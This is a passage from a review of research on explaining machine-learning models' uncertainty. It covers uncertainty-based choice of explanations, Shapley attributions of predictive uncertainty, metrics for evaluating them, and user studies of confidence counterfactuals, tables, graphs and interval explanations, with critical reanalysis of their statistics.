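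*Robust Explanations Through Uncertainty Decomposition* uses the split between epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty to decide which explanation to show. When epistemic uncertainty is high, the system withholds both feature attributions and counterfactuals and reports that the model lacks training. If only aleatoric uncertainty is high, it shows a counterfactual, and if both are low, it shows a feature attribution. The paper's reasoning is that when classes overlap, a case of another class is probably close by, so a small change to the input is enough to reach it. The nearest such case is far away when the classes are well separated, but attributions should be steadier there.

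The evidence on counterfactuals comes from ten small tabular datasets and three ways of estimating aleatoric uncertainty. The counterfactual for a case was the nearest training record with a label other than the predicted one. In 28 of 30 comparisons, cases with higher aleatoric uncertainty tended to have nearer counterfactuals. The rank correlations between uncertainty and distance (where −1 is a perfect inverse relation and 0 is none) ranged from −0.45 to −0.89 when uncertainty was estimated from each case's seven nearest neighbours. When it was estimated with the entropy formula above, using a random forest, the correlations were mostly weak, and on two datasets they were positive (0.15 and 0.30).

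The paper describes these counterfactuals as stable, but it measured only their distance. A nearby counterfactual may be unstable, because where classes mix, a slight change to the case can make a different record the nearest one. The strongest correlations also follow partly from how the neighbour-based estimate is defined. It is high when a case's neighbours belong to different classes, so a record of another class must be close.

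The paper did measure the stability of feature attributions, by changing each case slightly and recomputing its SHAP values. Attributions were generally less stable where aleatoric uncertainty was high. Removing the 30% of cases with the highest epistemic uncertainty often strengthened this relation for the neighbour-based estimate, for example from −0.31 to 0.52 on the wine data. For the entropy formula, removing them sometimes weakened the relation, for example from 0.56 to 0.17 on the iris data.

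The case for withholding explanations rests on two examples. One is the MNIST digit mentioned earlier, classified by a network deliberately trained on only 2,000 images. The other is a glass sample that was an outlier on the two features SHAP ranked highest. Both illustrate the idea convincingly, but the paper doesn't test whether withheld explanations are generally worse than the rest, or where the threshold for withholding them should be.

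The rule also checks only the original case. An employee with a very ordinary record would pass, and the explanation could still propose a negative daily rate. Sokol and colleagues build a check on the altered case into their search, which is more likely to catch this error, provided the model can detect unfamiliar inputs.

### Crediting the uncertainty to features

Most research on explaining uncertainty uses feature attribution rather than counterfactuals. The common tool is the Shapley value, from cooperative game theory. It adds features one at a time in every possible order and gives each feature the average change it causes in a quantity chosen by the researcher, called the value function. *Unveil Sources of Uncertainty* (Il Idrissi, Fernandes Machado and colleagues, 2025) uses the width of a conformal prediction interval. *A Hierarchy of Entropy-Shapley Games for Multivariate Predictive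 Uncertainty* (Koenen, Battistin and colleagues, 2026) uses the entropy of the predicted distribution, building on an earlier method called InfoSHAP.

A small example shows how far the two can differ. Suppose a model forecasts next month's overtime for an employee in sales. Her job grade affects only the expected number of hours, which has a standard deviation of 3 hours across grades. Her department affects only the spread around that number, which has a standard deviation of 4 hours in sales and 2 in accounts. Half of the staff work in each department.

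In the conformal method, leaving out a feature means training a new model without it. A model that doesn't know her grade has to treat the differences between grades as noise, so its intervals get wider. If the models are accurate and an interval is about four standard deviations wide, the widths are:

| Features the model uses | Remaining standard deviation | Interval width |
|---|---|---|
| none | √(9 + 10) = 4.36 | 17.4 hours |
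| grade | √10 = 3.16 | 12.6 hours |
| department | √(9 + 16) = 5 | 20 hours |
| both | √16 = 4 | 16 hours |

The 10 is the average of the two departments' variances, 16 and 4. Adding grade narrows the interval by 4.8 hours if it comes first and by 4 hours if it comes second, so its Shapley value, the average of the two, is −4.4 hours. Department's is +3.0 hours. Grade therefore gets more weight than department, although it has no effect on the spread.

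The entropy method keeps the full model and leaves out a feature by averaging over other employees' values for it. The entropy of a normal distribution is the logarithm of its standard deviation plus a constant, so it is 1 bit higher in sales than in accounts. Knowing that she works in sales adds 0.5 bits to the average entropy, and knowing her grade adds nothing, so the Shapley values are 0.5 for department and 0 for grade.

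Both answers are correct, but for different questions. The conformal values describe how much each feature helps to narrow the forecast, and the entropy values describe which features make this forecast less certain than the average one. A counterfactual on the full model would agree with the entropy values here, because the interval would be 8 hours wide instead of 16 if she worked in accounts, but would stay at 16 if she had a different grade.

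The published experiments fit this pattern. Koenen and colleagues simulated a forecast of four values and found that a feature that affected only the mean got an attribution of exactly zero. A feature that affected only the correlation between the values also got zero when they analysed each value separately, but it had a large effect when they took the earlier values into account. Il Idrissi and colleagues simulated data in which five features drive the mean, five drive the variance and one is irrelevant. Their width-based attributions fell between those for the mean and those for the variance. They think such differences arise because conformal intervals are based on quantiles, but the overtime example suggests that retraining without a feature also contributes.

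Retraining also takes a lot of computation, because 12 features give 4,096 combinations and each needs its own model. Il Idrissi and colleagues reduce this number by sampling some of the possible orders. In a test with 16 features, using 1,000 sampled orders took about a tenth as long as the exact calculation.

Both papers test their methods on numerical forecasts, where the mean and the spread can be cleanly separated. This isn't true of a two-class classifier, because the entropy of its prediction depends only on the probability, so a feature that changes the probability usually changes the uncertainty too. Koenen and colleagues acknowledge that entropy attributions also don't separate aleatoric from epistemic uncertainty unless the model does. Counterfactuals for total uncertainty have the same limitation.

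### Judging the attributions

Several methods give different answers, so researchers need a way to tell which attributions are good. In *No Single Metric Tells the Whole Story*, Schiller, Chiaburu and colleagues (2026) used eight metrics to evaluate attributions on wine-quality data and MNIST digits. They attributed uncertainty to features by running a network many times with randomly chosen parts switched off, explaining each run's prediction, and measuring how much each feature's score varied between runs.

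This procedure assumes that the underlying attribution method is deterministic. Integrated Gradients, which adds up the network's slopes between a baseline input and the real one, meets that condition. The versions of SHAP and LIME in the study rely on random samples and do not, so Schiller and colleagues expected the metrics to mark them down. These are four of the wine results, with neurons switched off at random:

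| Metric | Better if | Integrated Gradients | SHAP | LIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeatability, by cosine similarity | higher | 0.979 | 0.964 | 0.947 |
| Repeatability, by rank correlation | higher | 0.967 | 0.005 | 0.128 |
| Relative input stability | lower | 25.9 | 4.5 | 510.4 |
| Rank improvement | higher | 0.719 | −0.498 | −2.012 |

The first two rows both measure whether repeated runs give the same attribution, but they lead to opposite conclusions about SHAP. Cosine similarity compares the overall direction of two lists of numbers, so it is high whenever all the entries are positive and of similar size. For example, the lists (1.0, 1.1, 1.2) and (1.2, 1.1, 1.0) have a cosine similarity of 0.99, although they rank the features in opposite orders. A reader who wants to know which feature contributes most needs the rank correlation.

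Relative input stability measures how much the attribution changes when the input changes slightly. SHAP scored best on the wine data, contrary to what Schiller and colleagues expected. They found that a few extreme cases dominate the averages for this metric, which makes it a poor basis for choosing a method.

Rank improvement is one measure of what they call conveyance, or whether added uncertainty shows up in the attribution. They moved one feature four standard deviations above its mean and checked whether it rose in the ranking. Their other conveyance metric compares the attribution with a mathematical approximation of how the randomness should spread through the network. Across cases, the two metrics were almost uncorrelated, with coefficients between −0.11 and 0.09 on the wine data.

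The two metrics can also rank methods differently. On MNIST, when connections rather than neurons were switched off, a gradient-based version of SHAP came first of four methods on rank improvement and last on the cosine version of the other metric. Schiller and colleagues regard the two metrics as complementary, which is reasonable given how differently the metrics work. But they tested pairs of metrics against each other only for conveyance, so their study does not show how well the other metrics agree.

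The usual test of whether an attribution is faithful to the model replaces the highest-scoring features with baseline values and checks whether the uncertainty falls. Schiller and colleagues warn that this replacement can push the input outside the training data and create new epistemic uncertainty. A correct attribution could therefore fail the test.

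## Do people understand the model better with them?

Two experiments have directly tested whether confidence counterfactuals help people understand a model. Antorán and colleagues tested CLUE's explanations, and Le and colleagues tested their own tables and graphs. Both used task prediction, asking participants how certain the model would be in new cases. This tests only part of what understanding can mean. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026), a study of explanation quality, treats the ability to predict a model as one of several abilities that make up understanding.

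Both experiments found that the explanations helped. But the CLUE study was very small, and the control group in Le and colleagues' study had so little information that its lower scores are hard to interpret.

### Predicting whether the model will be certain

Antorán and colleagues recruited graduate students in machine learning as stand-ins for practitioners in industry. Each question showed two people from a dataset, one labelled "uncertain" and the other "certain", and asked whether the model would be certain about a third person. "Uncertain" meant that the person was among the roughly 20% of cases on which the model was most uncertain. Nine questions used the LSAT data on law students and nine used the COMPAS data on criminal defendants.

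In one COMPAS question, all three people were men under 25 who faced a misdemeanour charge. The "uncertain" man was Caucasian, had reoffended before and had one prior conviction. The "certain" man was African-American and had no such record. The third man was Hispanic and also had no record, so the students had to work out whether race or the criminal record explained the difference in certainty.

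The survey had four versions, each taken by ten students, which differed only in where the "certain" person came from. This person was CLUE's counterfactual in the first version, the result of a single gradient step (local sensitivity) in the second, a similar real person picked by hand in the third, and a random person from the test set in the fourth. To avoid choosing convenient questions themselves, Antorán and colleagues had a pilot participant select the test cases and pair each with a similar "uncertain" one.

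These are the percentages of correct answers, with a column for each source of the "certain" example:

| Questions | CLUE | Chosen by a person | Random | Local sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 82.22 | 62.22 | 61.67 | 52.78 |
| LSAT | 83.33 | 61.11 | 62.22 | 56.67 |
| COMPAS | 81.11 | 63.33 | 61.11 | 48.89 |
| Model certain about the third person | 71.00 | 38.00 | 31.00 | 20.90 |
| Model uncertain about the third person | 96.25 | 92.50 | 100 | 92.50 |

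The overall percentages imply that the model was certain about the third person in ten questions and uncertain in eight. Students did well on those eight whichever version they took. The pilot participant had matched the test cases to similar "uncertain" examples, so a student could do well just by answering "uncertain" whenever a test case looked like one of those examples.

CLUE's whole advantage comes from the ten questions whose right answer was "certain". Students who saw random examples answered "uncertain" 83% of the time, although that was the right answer to only 44% of the questions. Students who saw CLUE's examples answered "uncertain" 59% of the time and still recognised nearly all the uncertain cases. CLUE therefore helped students distinguish certain cases from uncertain ones, as well as making them answer "certain" more often.

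Students shown local sensitivity explanations scored below 56%, the score they would have got by answering "certain" to every question. Antorán and colleagues conclude that linear explanations of a non-linear model mislead people.

More surprisingly, hand-picked examples helped no more than random ones, even though, like CLUE's counterfactuals, they were similar cases about which the model was certain. Antorán and colleagues suspect that CLUE finds a relevant contrast more often because it can generate one, whereas a person has to choose from real records. If so, the study is evidence for CLUE's counterfactuals in particular, and a similar case with a different certainty label may not help much by itself.

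The reported p-values range from 0.00002 for CLUE against hand-picked examples to 0.0000000026 for CLUE against local sensitivity. A p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the versions were equally good. Antorán and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that their observations may depend on one another, which would violate the test's assumptions, but they argue that the p-values are low enough to give confidence anyway.

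That reply is weaker than it looks, because this problem is partly why the p-values are so low. With ten people in each group, an exact two-sided rank test can't give a p-value below about 0.00001, even if every student in one group beats every student in the other. The published values do fit a calculation that treats all 180 answers to each version as independent. That calculation gives a z-score of 4.2 (the difference divided by its standard error) for 148 correct answers with CLUE against 112 with hand-picked examples.

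But a student who misreads one question will probably misread others. If the correlation between a student's answers were 0.1, the z-score would fall to about 2.6 and the p-value would rise to 0.01. At a correlation of 0.2, the z-score would be about 2.0 and the p-value about 0.04. CLUE's lead is probably real for these questions, but much less certain than it appears from the published figures. All the students answered the same questions, so the lead could be larger or smaller with different ones.

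Antorán and colleagues also ran a smaller study with handwritten 4s, 7s and 9s. The training data excluded most of the 7s with a dash through the stem and the 4s with a closed top, so the network was uncertain about such digits. Five students saw five digits labelled as certain or uncertain, then predicted the label for ten new ones and got 67% right. Five others also saw CLUEs for the uncertain digits and got 88% right.

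Both groups saw the labels and only one saw counterfactuals, so this comparison isolates the effect of counterfactuals better than the main study does. But each group had only five people, and the network's weaknesses were easy to show in a picture.

### Picking the person with the highest score

Le and colleagues ran a larger study with people who were not specialists. They recruited 180 workers in the United States with strong records on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. Half worked with a model that predicts whether someone earns more than 50,000 dollars, and the other half with a human-resources (HR) model that predicts whether an employee will leave. Both models were logistic regressions with seven features.

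In each half, Le and colleagues randomly assigned 30 participants to each of three groups. The control group got no explanations, the second got counterfactuals in a table, and the third got graphs of the confidence score. Everyone in the same half answered the same ten questions. Each question described three people and gave the model's prediction, and participants had to pick the person whose prediction the model was most confident in. The two groups with explanations saw one or two per question, depending on how many features differed between the three people.

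Participants earned 1 point for a correct answer and lost 2 for a wrong one. They could also answer that they did not have enough information, which scored 0. Le and colleagues made the penalty for errors large to imitate high-stakes decisions. Everyone received at least 7 dollars, plus 20 cents for each point above zero.

Both explanation groups scored significantly higher than the control group in both studies. The 2022 preprint by Le and colleagues gives the comparisons separately:

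| Comparison of prediction scores | Income study | HR study |
|---|---|---|
| Table against control | r = 0.41, p = 0.005 | r = 0.85, p < 0.001 |
| Graph against control | r = 0.62, p < 0.001 | r = 0.87, p < 0.001 |
| Graph against table | r = 0.23, p = 0.13 | r = 0.03, p = 0.86 |

The effect size r is a rank correlation. If we draw one person at random from each group, an r of 0.41 means the person with the table scores higher about 70% of the time, counting ties as half. An r of 0.85 means about 92%. These are large differences, especially in the HR study.

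Le and colleagues found no significant difference in understanding between tables and graphs. Scores in the HR study were almost identical. The income study can't rule out a moderate advantage for graphs, because with 30 people in each group, r must reach about 0.3 for the p-value to fall below 0.05.

Participants also wrote down why they chose each answer, and Le and colleagues coded the reasons given by the explanation groups. In each group, between 77% and 89% of the codes belonged to correct answers. This is only a rough measure of accuracy, because one text could get several codes and the coders dropped 88 poor-quality texts. But it is far above the one in three expected from guessing, so most participants could use the explanations.

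### What the control group had to go on

The control group saw the three people and the predicted class but no confidence scores, and had to guess which score was highest. The explanation groups saw scores for several versions of a person. No group saw scores without counterfactuals, so the study can't separate the effect of explaining the confidence from the effect of simply showing it.

The experiment had no fourth group that saw a few randomly chosen employees with their confidence scores before each HR question. Such a group might have noticed that the model is more confident that someone will leave when the daily rate is low. If it had scored as well as the table group, the benefit would have come from seeing scores, and the search for nearby counterfactuals would have added nothing. The random version of the CLUE survey was a control of this kind, since those students also saw labels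 for the model's certainty. Students shown CLUE's explanations scored about 20 percentage points higher, but that survey used a different model, different explanations and different participants.

The scoring makes the gap harder to interpret, because a low score in the control group could reflect a willingness to gamble as well as a lack of understanding. A correct answer gains one point and a wrong answer loses two, so participants should answer only if they are more than two-thirds sure. Guessing blindly among three people loses one point per question on average. A control participant who knew nothing about the model would do best to abstain every time and score 0, while one who guessed every time would average −10.

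The payment rule also encouraged some guessing. Participants lost no money for scores below zero, so guessing once and abstaining nine times gave them a one-in-three chance of an extra 20 cents, while always abstaining earned no bonus.

The control group could also use common sense. One income question described three married 25-year-olds with bachelor's degrees who worked 30 hours a week. One had a service job, one was a manager and one worked in a skilled specialty. The model predicted that all three earned less than $50,000. Many people would guess, correctly, that it was most confident about the service worker. Common sense is probably less useful for predicting how a model treats job levels or daily rates, which may be why the explanations made a bigger difference in the HR study.

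Some participants had to infer little to answer the same question. The example explanation that Le and colleagues print, about the 63-year-old service worker, lists the model's confidence for a service occupation, a skilled specialty and a manager, and the question asks about the same three occupations. A participant only had to find the highest number in the explanation and assume that the order was the same for a 25-year-old. In a logistic regression that gives each feature its own weight, this assumption is correct as long as the predicted class stays the same. The preprint has a similar pair of examples, with marital status instead of occupation.

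In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, the researchers hid the model's classification during the test so that participants could not read off the answer. Participants in the income study did not see the scores of the three people in the question, but they could read off the order from an explanation like this one. Applying the explanation to someone else takes some understanding of the model, though not much. Asking about values between those in the explanation, or about two features changing at once, would be a better test. Some of the ten questions did go beyond the values in the explanation, and some participants declined to answer those.

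Despite these problems, the study shows that non-specialists can use counterfactual explanations of confidence to learn which changes make a model more or less confident. Explanations of predictions don't necessarily teach them that. *Why not both?* (Papantonis and Belle, 2023) cites a 2020 experiment in which explanations of predictions failed to help people distinguish high-confidence predictions from low-confidence ones.

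Papantonis and Belle also give some indirect evidence that showing scores is not enough to improve understanding. They asked 112 Mechanical Turk workers to predict salaries with a model's help, and compared the effects of uncertainty estimates and explanations. Uncertainty estimates were enough to make the workers' predictions more accurate, but it was explanations that improved their understanding of the model, both self-reported and measured. However, those explanations were not about confidence. In the task set by Le and colleagues, participants had to predict the confidence scores, so seeing some of them would probably have helped more.

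### The ratings of trust and satisfaction

After the questions, all participants rated their trust in the model on 10-point scales, and the explanation groups also rated their satisfaction with the explanations. The trust ratings covered eight aspects, including whether the model seemed predictable, reliable and safe. The 2023 paper by Le and colleagues reports that both kinds of explanation increased trust as well as understanding in both studies, with p below 0.005 and r above 0.41. Graphs were also rated higher than tables on trust and satisfaction, but only in the income study.

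The separate figures in the preprint are weaker for trust. With tables, r was only 0.21 in the income study and 0.34 in the HR study, both below the 0.41 in the published summary. Some of the p-values also look too small for these effect sizes. For two groups of 30, the z-score in the rank test that Le and colleagues used is about 6.65 times r if there are no ties. An r of 0.26 then gives a z-score of 1.7 and a p-value of 0.08. The last column of this table repeats the calculation for the other ratings:

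| Comparison of ratings | r | Reported p | p calculated from r |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust, income: table against control | 0.21 | < 0.001 | 0.16 |
| Trust, income: graph against control | 0.51 | < 0.001 | < 0.001 |
| Trust, income: graph against table | 0.26 | < 0.05 in 2022, < 0.001 in 2023 | 0.08 |
| Satisfaction, income: graph against table | 0.28 | < 0.001 | 0.06 |
| Trust, HR: table against control | 0.34 | < 0.001 | 0.02 |
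| Trust, HR: graph against control | 0.43 | < 0.001 | 0.004 |

The same calculation gives results close to the reported values for the prediction scores. It gives 0.006 for the table against the control group in the income study, where the reported value is 0.005, and 0.13 for the graph against the table, the same as the reported value. So the mismatch seems specific to the ratings.

One possible explanation is that the analysis counted each person's eight ratings separately. That would give 240 ratings in each group instead of 30, and the z-score would be about 19 times r. Even an r of 0.21 would then give a p-value below 0.001, and every value reported in the table would fit. The preprint calls the trust scale "an aggregation of eight metrics", which could mean an average for each person or a pool of all the ratings. This arithmetic uses only published figures and doesn't establish that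 there was an error.

If the ratings were pooled, the p-values overstate the evidence, because someone who finds a model reliable will probably also find it safe. The effect could still be significant, since averaging each person's eight ratings would remove some of the noise and could raise r. Without the individual ratings, the most doubtful results are the effect of tables on trust in the income study and the advantage of graphs over tables. The effect of graphs on trust is significant in both studies either way.

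The advantage of graphs was also inconsistent. In the HR study, the p-values for graphs against tables were 0.1 for trust and 0.06 for satisfaction. Le and colleagues suggest that participants' prior knowledge may explain why the income study came out differently, but there may be little difference to explain. *Explaining the Uncertainty in AI-Assisted Decision Making* (Le, 2023), a summary of her doctoral project, describes the difference between graphs and tables as minimal for understanding, trust and satisfaction.

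The comparison with the control group has another weakness. People in that group rated the model just after answering ten questions with little information to help them and a penalty for every mistake. Some may have rated the model as unpredictable only because they lacked the information to predict it. The other groups' higher trust could therefore come partly from having found the test easier.

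### Evidence since 2023

As of October 2026, no one seems to have published a direct replication of either experiment. Le planned further studies on whether explanations of uncertainty improve people's decisions, and on how people use information about aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty. Task prediction can't be used to study either question, because participants only predict the model's confidence and don't make decisions with the model's help.

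Newer work on other counterfactuals gives some reason for caution. *Improving understanding and trust in AI* (Röber, Goedhart and colleagues, 2026) tested explanations of house-price predictions, and no type made people significantly better at predicting the model's output.

A replication of the study by Le and colleagues would mainly need a group that sees confidence scores without counterfactuals, but it would also need more people. They chose 30 per group based on differences of about 0.7 standard deviations between the control and explanation groups. The difference between seeing scores alone and seeing them with counterfactuals is presumably smaller. If it were half as large, a study would need about 130 people per group for an 80% chance of detecting it.

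## How do people read these explanations, and which form works best?

In the experiment by Le and colleagues, participants scored similarly with tables and graphs, but their written reasons show that they made different mistakes with each. The codes for these 1,112 texts record whether each answer was right, wrong or a refusal to decide, and the reasoning behind it.

### Looking up a category and following a trend

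On questions about categorical features, such as occupation, most people who answered correctly found the question's categories in the explanation and compared their scores. Depending on the group, this reasoning accounts for 89% to 100% of the codes for correct answers. It is a sensible approach because categories often have no order.

For numeric features, such as daily rate, at least 98% of the codes for correct answers were given to people who had spotted a trend. For example, they noticed that the model is more confident that someone will leave when pay is lower.

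The wrong answers and refusals differ more between the forms. This table adds up the codes for categorical and numeric features:

| Reason | Table, income | Graph, income | Table, HR | Graph, HR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong: read the trend or ranking backwards | 36 | 20 | 4 | 18 |
| Wrong: assumed a trend across categories | 0 | 0 | 39 | 21 |
| Wrong: misjudged a small difference | 5 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
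| Wrong: matched the nearest example instead of using the trend | 1 | 0 | 7 | 0 |
| Refused: saw no trend | 12 | 5 | 13 | 7 |
| Refused: the people in the question differed from the one explained | 10 | 0 | 11 | 0 |
| Refused: the values were outside the range shown | 1 | 9 | 2 | 6 |

The false trends across categories appeared only in the HR study, where most explanations of categorical features used numbers for the categories. One question was about job level, and the confidence score did not steadily rise or fall with it. A participant who was given a table wrote that people with a higher job level "had a higher confidence rating", while one who was given a graph saw that confidence was highest at level 2.

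Le and colleagues recommend text labels instead of numbers because nobody made this mistake in the income study, where every category had a text label. But the two studies used different models and data, so the labels may not be the only reason for the difference. Job levels also have a natural order, and labels such as "junior" and "senior" might suggest the same false trend. For ordered categories, they recommend a graph, a recommendation consistent with the drop from 39 errors to 21.

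They also conclude that tables are hard to read when the scores are close. In one income question, the confidence was 93% for a manager and 91% for a skilled specialty, and some table readers chose the skilled specialty. Across all the questions, though, table readers made seven such errors and graph readers made six.

One participant misread the table in an HR question about three employees with daily rates of 200, 201 and 247. In the explanation, the model was most confident that the employee would leave at a rate of 400. The right answer was 200, because the model's confidence in this prediction rises as pay falls. The participant chose 247 because it was the closest to 400.

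Le and colleagues take this as a sign that table readers compare cases and overlook trends. This participant clearly did, but only eight wrong answers from table readers were coded as this mistake. Of the 182 codes given to their correct answers on numeric features, 178 were for using the trend. A better argument for graphs is that table readers refused to answer because they saw no trend about twice as often as graph readers did (25 times against 12).

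The most common error was reading the explanation backwards and choosing the person with the lowest confidence. It accounts for 78 of the 159 codes for wrong answers, split almost evenly between tables and graphs. People may confuse confidence in a prediction with the predicted outcome. When the model predicts a low income, someone who takes high confidence to mean high earnings will pick the wrong person. A label such as "confidence that this person earns less than $50,000" might help, but Le and colleagues did not test one and give no design advice on this error.

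### How far the advice depends on a linear model

Both models in the study were logistic regressions, which affects how to judge whether someone read an explanation well. In 21 cases, table readers declined to answer because the people in the question differed from the person in the explanation. One such reader had seen an explanation about a sales representative and then had to judge three laboratory technicians. The reader had noticed that lower pay went with higher confidence but wasn't sure this would hold for another job.

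In these models it does hold for employees with the same prediction, because daily rate has the same weight for everyone. In a neural network or a random forest (a large set of decision trees), daily rate could matter a lot for sales representatives and hardly at all for technicians. The participant's doubt would then be justified, but in this experiment the participant lost the chance to earn a point because of it.

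No one who read a graph gave this reason for refusing, although a graph also describes only one person. Graphs may encourage people to apply what they see to everyone. That raised scores here, but it could mislead people about a model in which features interact.

Graph readers refused to answer 15 times because the values in the question lay beyond the plotted range, compared with three times for table readers. Le and colleagues advise designers not to expect people to extrapolate, and to show every point they may need. This is good advice for any model, although extrapolating would have worked with a logistic regression, where the trend continues in the same direction until the prediction changes. A random forest's output stops changing once a value is past the last threshold in its trees, so extending the curve would give the wrong answer.

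The advice to prefer graphs for numeric features probably applies to nonlinear models too, at least for explaining a single case, because a table with two alternative values can't show that the confidence rises and then falls between them. Le and colleagues consider tables suitable for models that predict by comparing a case with similar past cases, because comparing examples is close to what these models do.

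### Categories may be easier to learn than numbers

Warren, Keane and Byrne (2022), in *Features of Explainability*, tested whether people understand counterfactuals about categories better than counterfactuals about numbers. A simulated app called SafeLimit predicted whether a person was over the legal alcohol limit for driving, using the Widmark equation, a standard way to estimate blood alcohol. The counterfactuals explained the app's predictions, not its confidence in them. The app used three numeric features (units of alcohol, body weight and duration of drinking) and two categorical ones (gender, and whether the stomach was full or empty).

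Warren and colleagues assigned 127 people to three groups. After each of 40 training cases, everyone learned the app's answer, along with a text of one of these kinds:

| Group | People | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual | 41 | With 3 units instead of 4, John would have been under the limit. |
| Causal | 43 | John is over the limit because he drank 4 units. |
| Control | 43 | John is over the limit. |

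Participants then judged 40 new cases without feedback or explanations. Over both phases, the counterfactual group answered 63.6% correctly, the causal group 61.4% and the control group 59.0%. Only the difference between the counterfactual and control groups was significant. That difference is about two more correct answers in 40, and none of the groups did much better than the 50% expected from guessing "over" or "under".

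People also rated counterfactuals as more satisfying than causal explanations (27.8 against 22.8 on a scale from 8 to 40). However, the control group's bare statements scored 25.9, which was not significantly different from either. *How people reason with counterfactual and causal explanations for Artificial Intelligence decisions* (Celar and Byrne, 2023) similarly found that people judged counterfactuals more helpful than causal explanations but did not predict the AI's decisions more accurately with them.

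In the SafeLimit experiment, accuracy on the two categorical features, gender and stomach fullness, improved from training to testing, while accuracy on the numeric features stayed about the same. By the test phase, people did better on both categorical features than on weight or duration. The improvement did not depend on the type of explanation, so it seems to have come from practice with the cases and is weak evidence that counterfactuals in particular work better with categories.

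The categories may also have been easier only because they had fewer values. In the test phase, accuracy was higher for features with fewer different values in the materials, which had 60 for duration, 36 for weight, 4 for units and 2 for each categorical feature. If so, a categorical feature such as occupation, with 20 values, might be harder to learn than a numeric feature with four. Warren and colleagues tested only two-valued categories and leave this question open.

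Another possible explanation is how the cases were chosen. For the gender questions, Warren and colleagues kept a case only if switching the person's gender changed the app's answer. The Widmark equation gives women a higher blood-alcohol level than men for the same drinks and body weight, so every woman in these cases must have been over the limit and every man under it.

The test questions also named the feature to consider, so anyone who noticed the pattern could have answered all eight gender questions correctly without understanding the app any better. The same shortcut works for stomach fullness if the app always treats a full stomach as lowering the level. It doesn't work for weight and duration, because no single value determines the answer.

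Follow-up work includes *Categorical and Continuous Features in Counterfactual Explanations of AI Systems* (Warren, Byrne and Keane, 2024). Warren's doctoral thesis, *User-centred Counterfactual Explanations for Explainable AI* (2024), covers the SafeLimit experiment and two later ones with 136 and 211 people. She concludes from all three that people understand explanations about categorical features more readily than continuous ones, and that counterfactual explanations work slightly better than causal ones.

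Designers can't always choose counterfactuals that change only categorical features, because these are rare in real datasets. Warren, Smyth and Keane therefore convert numeric values into categories in *“Better” Counterfactuals, Ones People Can Understand*. A user might then read that an employee's pay would have to be "medium" instead of "low".

Converting numbers to categories loses much of the information in an explanation of a confidence score. The invented employee's margin of confidence is 70% at a daily rate of 300 dollars. If "medium" covers rates from 400 to 600 dollars, the confidence falls from 58% to 26% within that category. A manager who asked why the score is 70% and not 40% could not tell whether medium pay would be enough to lower it to 40%. Giving both the category and the number would probably be better.

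### A single point or a range of values

A counterfactual can also give a range for each feature instead of a single value. For the same employee, the point counterfactual is that a daily rate of 522 dollars would lower the model's confidence to 40%. An interval counterfactual could be that at any rate between 522 and 734 dollars, the model would still predict that she leaves, but with less than 40% confidence.

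With two features, the ranges must hold for every combination of values. For example, any daily rate from 550 to 650 dollars together with any overtime from 8 to 10 hours gives a confidence between 2% and 35%, and the prediction remains "leave".

Röber and colleagues compared points and intervals in an experiment on house prices. They recruited 236 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, nearly all of whom had a university degree. The AI was a random forest trained on 2,000 synthetic records based on the Dutch housing market. It used ten features of each house, such as living area and year of construction.

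Röber and colleagues randomly assigned each person to one of four groups. One group got no explanations, one got feature importance scores calculated with SHAP, one got point counterfactuals, and one got interval counterfactuals. The counterfactuals showed how a house would have to differ for the AI to predict a price 50,000 euros lower. Each interval covered 10% of a feature's full range. Participants saw the explanations as sentences, tables or pictures, again at random.

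The experiment had three blocks:

| Block | Trials | What participants saw | Task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | the house, the AI's prediction and any explanation | estimate the true price |
| 2 | 20 | the house only | estimate the true price and the AI's prediction |
| 3 | 30 | the house, with three features hidden in half of the trials | let the AI estimate the price or do it themselves |

In the first block, only the interval group made significantly smaller errors than the control group. The coefficients were −0.164 for intervals, −0.123 for points (p = 0.079) and −0.097 for feature importance (p = 0.163). Röber and colleagues transformed and rescaled the errors, so the interval group's advantage over the control group is roughly a sixth of a standard deviation.

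In the second block, no group was significantly better than another at estimating either the true price or the AI's prediction. In the third block, when all the features were visible, only the interval group chose the AI significantly more often than the control group did. When three features were hidden, people in every group chose the AI in more than half of the trials, and the explanations made no significant difference.

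The coefficient for choosing the AI was 3.99, which multiplies the odds by about 54. That would raise a person's rate of choosing the AI from, for example, 50% of trials to 98%. Such a large figure probably reflects big differences between people, some of whom may have chosen the AI almost every time, so it's a poor guide to the average effect.

Röber and colleagues treat the smaller errors in the first block as a sign that people understood the model better, but the results fit greater reliance on the AI at least as well. Participants could see the AI's prediction in that block, and in the third block they tended to make larger errors when they relied on themselves than when they followed the AI. Staying closer to the AI's prediction would therefore have improved their estimates by itself. The interval group's advantage disappeared once the prediction was hidden, and this group was the most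 willing to let the AI decide.

Röber and colleagues found no significant differences between the types of explanation, so the experiment does not support the abstract's claim that intervals were clearly superior. In the first block, intervals and points differed by only 0.041. The reported p-value for points implies a standard error of about 0.07, and a comparison between two groups of similar size would have about the same error. Intervals and points fell on opposite sides of the significance threshold, but a difference this small could easily be due to chance.

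The abstract also calls the design "within-subjects", which would mean that each person tried all four conditions, but each person tried only one. Differences between the people in the groups therefore add noise to the comparison. For example, men made larger errors than women and relied less on the AI, and no other characteristic that Röber and colleagues recorded explained why.

The task also differed from explaining confidence, because the random forest predicted a price (a regression task) and the explanations did not mention how certain the prediction was. A range might help more with confidence scores, since people often want to know whether a score is high or low rather than its exact value. But it could also help less, because readers would have to keep track of ranges for both the inputs and the scores.

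### Ranges that explain large errors

An earlier method that uses ranges more directly addresses when to doubt a model. In *Why Does My Model Fail?*, Lucic, Haned and de Rijke (2019) wanted to help analysts at the Dutch retailer Ahold Delhaize understand why some sales forecasts had large errors. They counted an error as large if it was unusually far above the middle half of all errors. About 4% of the forecasts had errors this large.

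Their program takes the five features that mattered most for a forecast and replaces their values with random ones from the normal range. It keeps the altered versions that no longer have a large error. For each feature, it then reports the average of the kept values, plus or minus one standard deviation, and whether predicted sales rise or fall as that feature increases. In one example, a store had 9,628 contract hours, while the reasonable range was 4,140 to 6,565.

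Röber and colleagues describe these as ranges in which the prediction would have high confidence, but the method compares forecasts with actual sales and never uses a confidence score. It therefore works only after the sales figures are known. The ranges also come with no guarantee, because they summarise each feature separately and leave out some values that gave acceptable forecasts.

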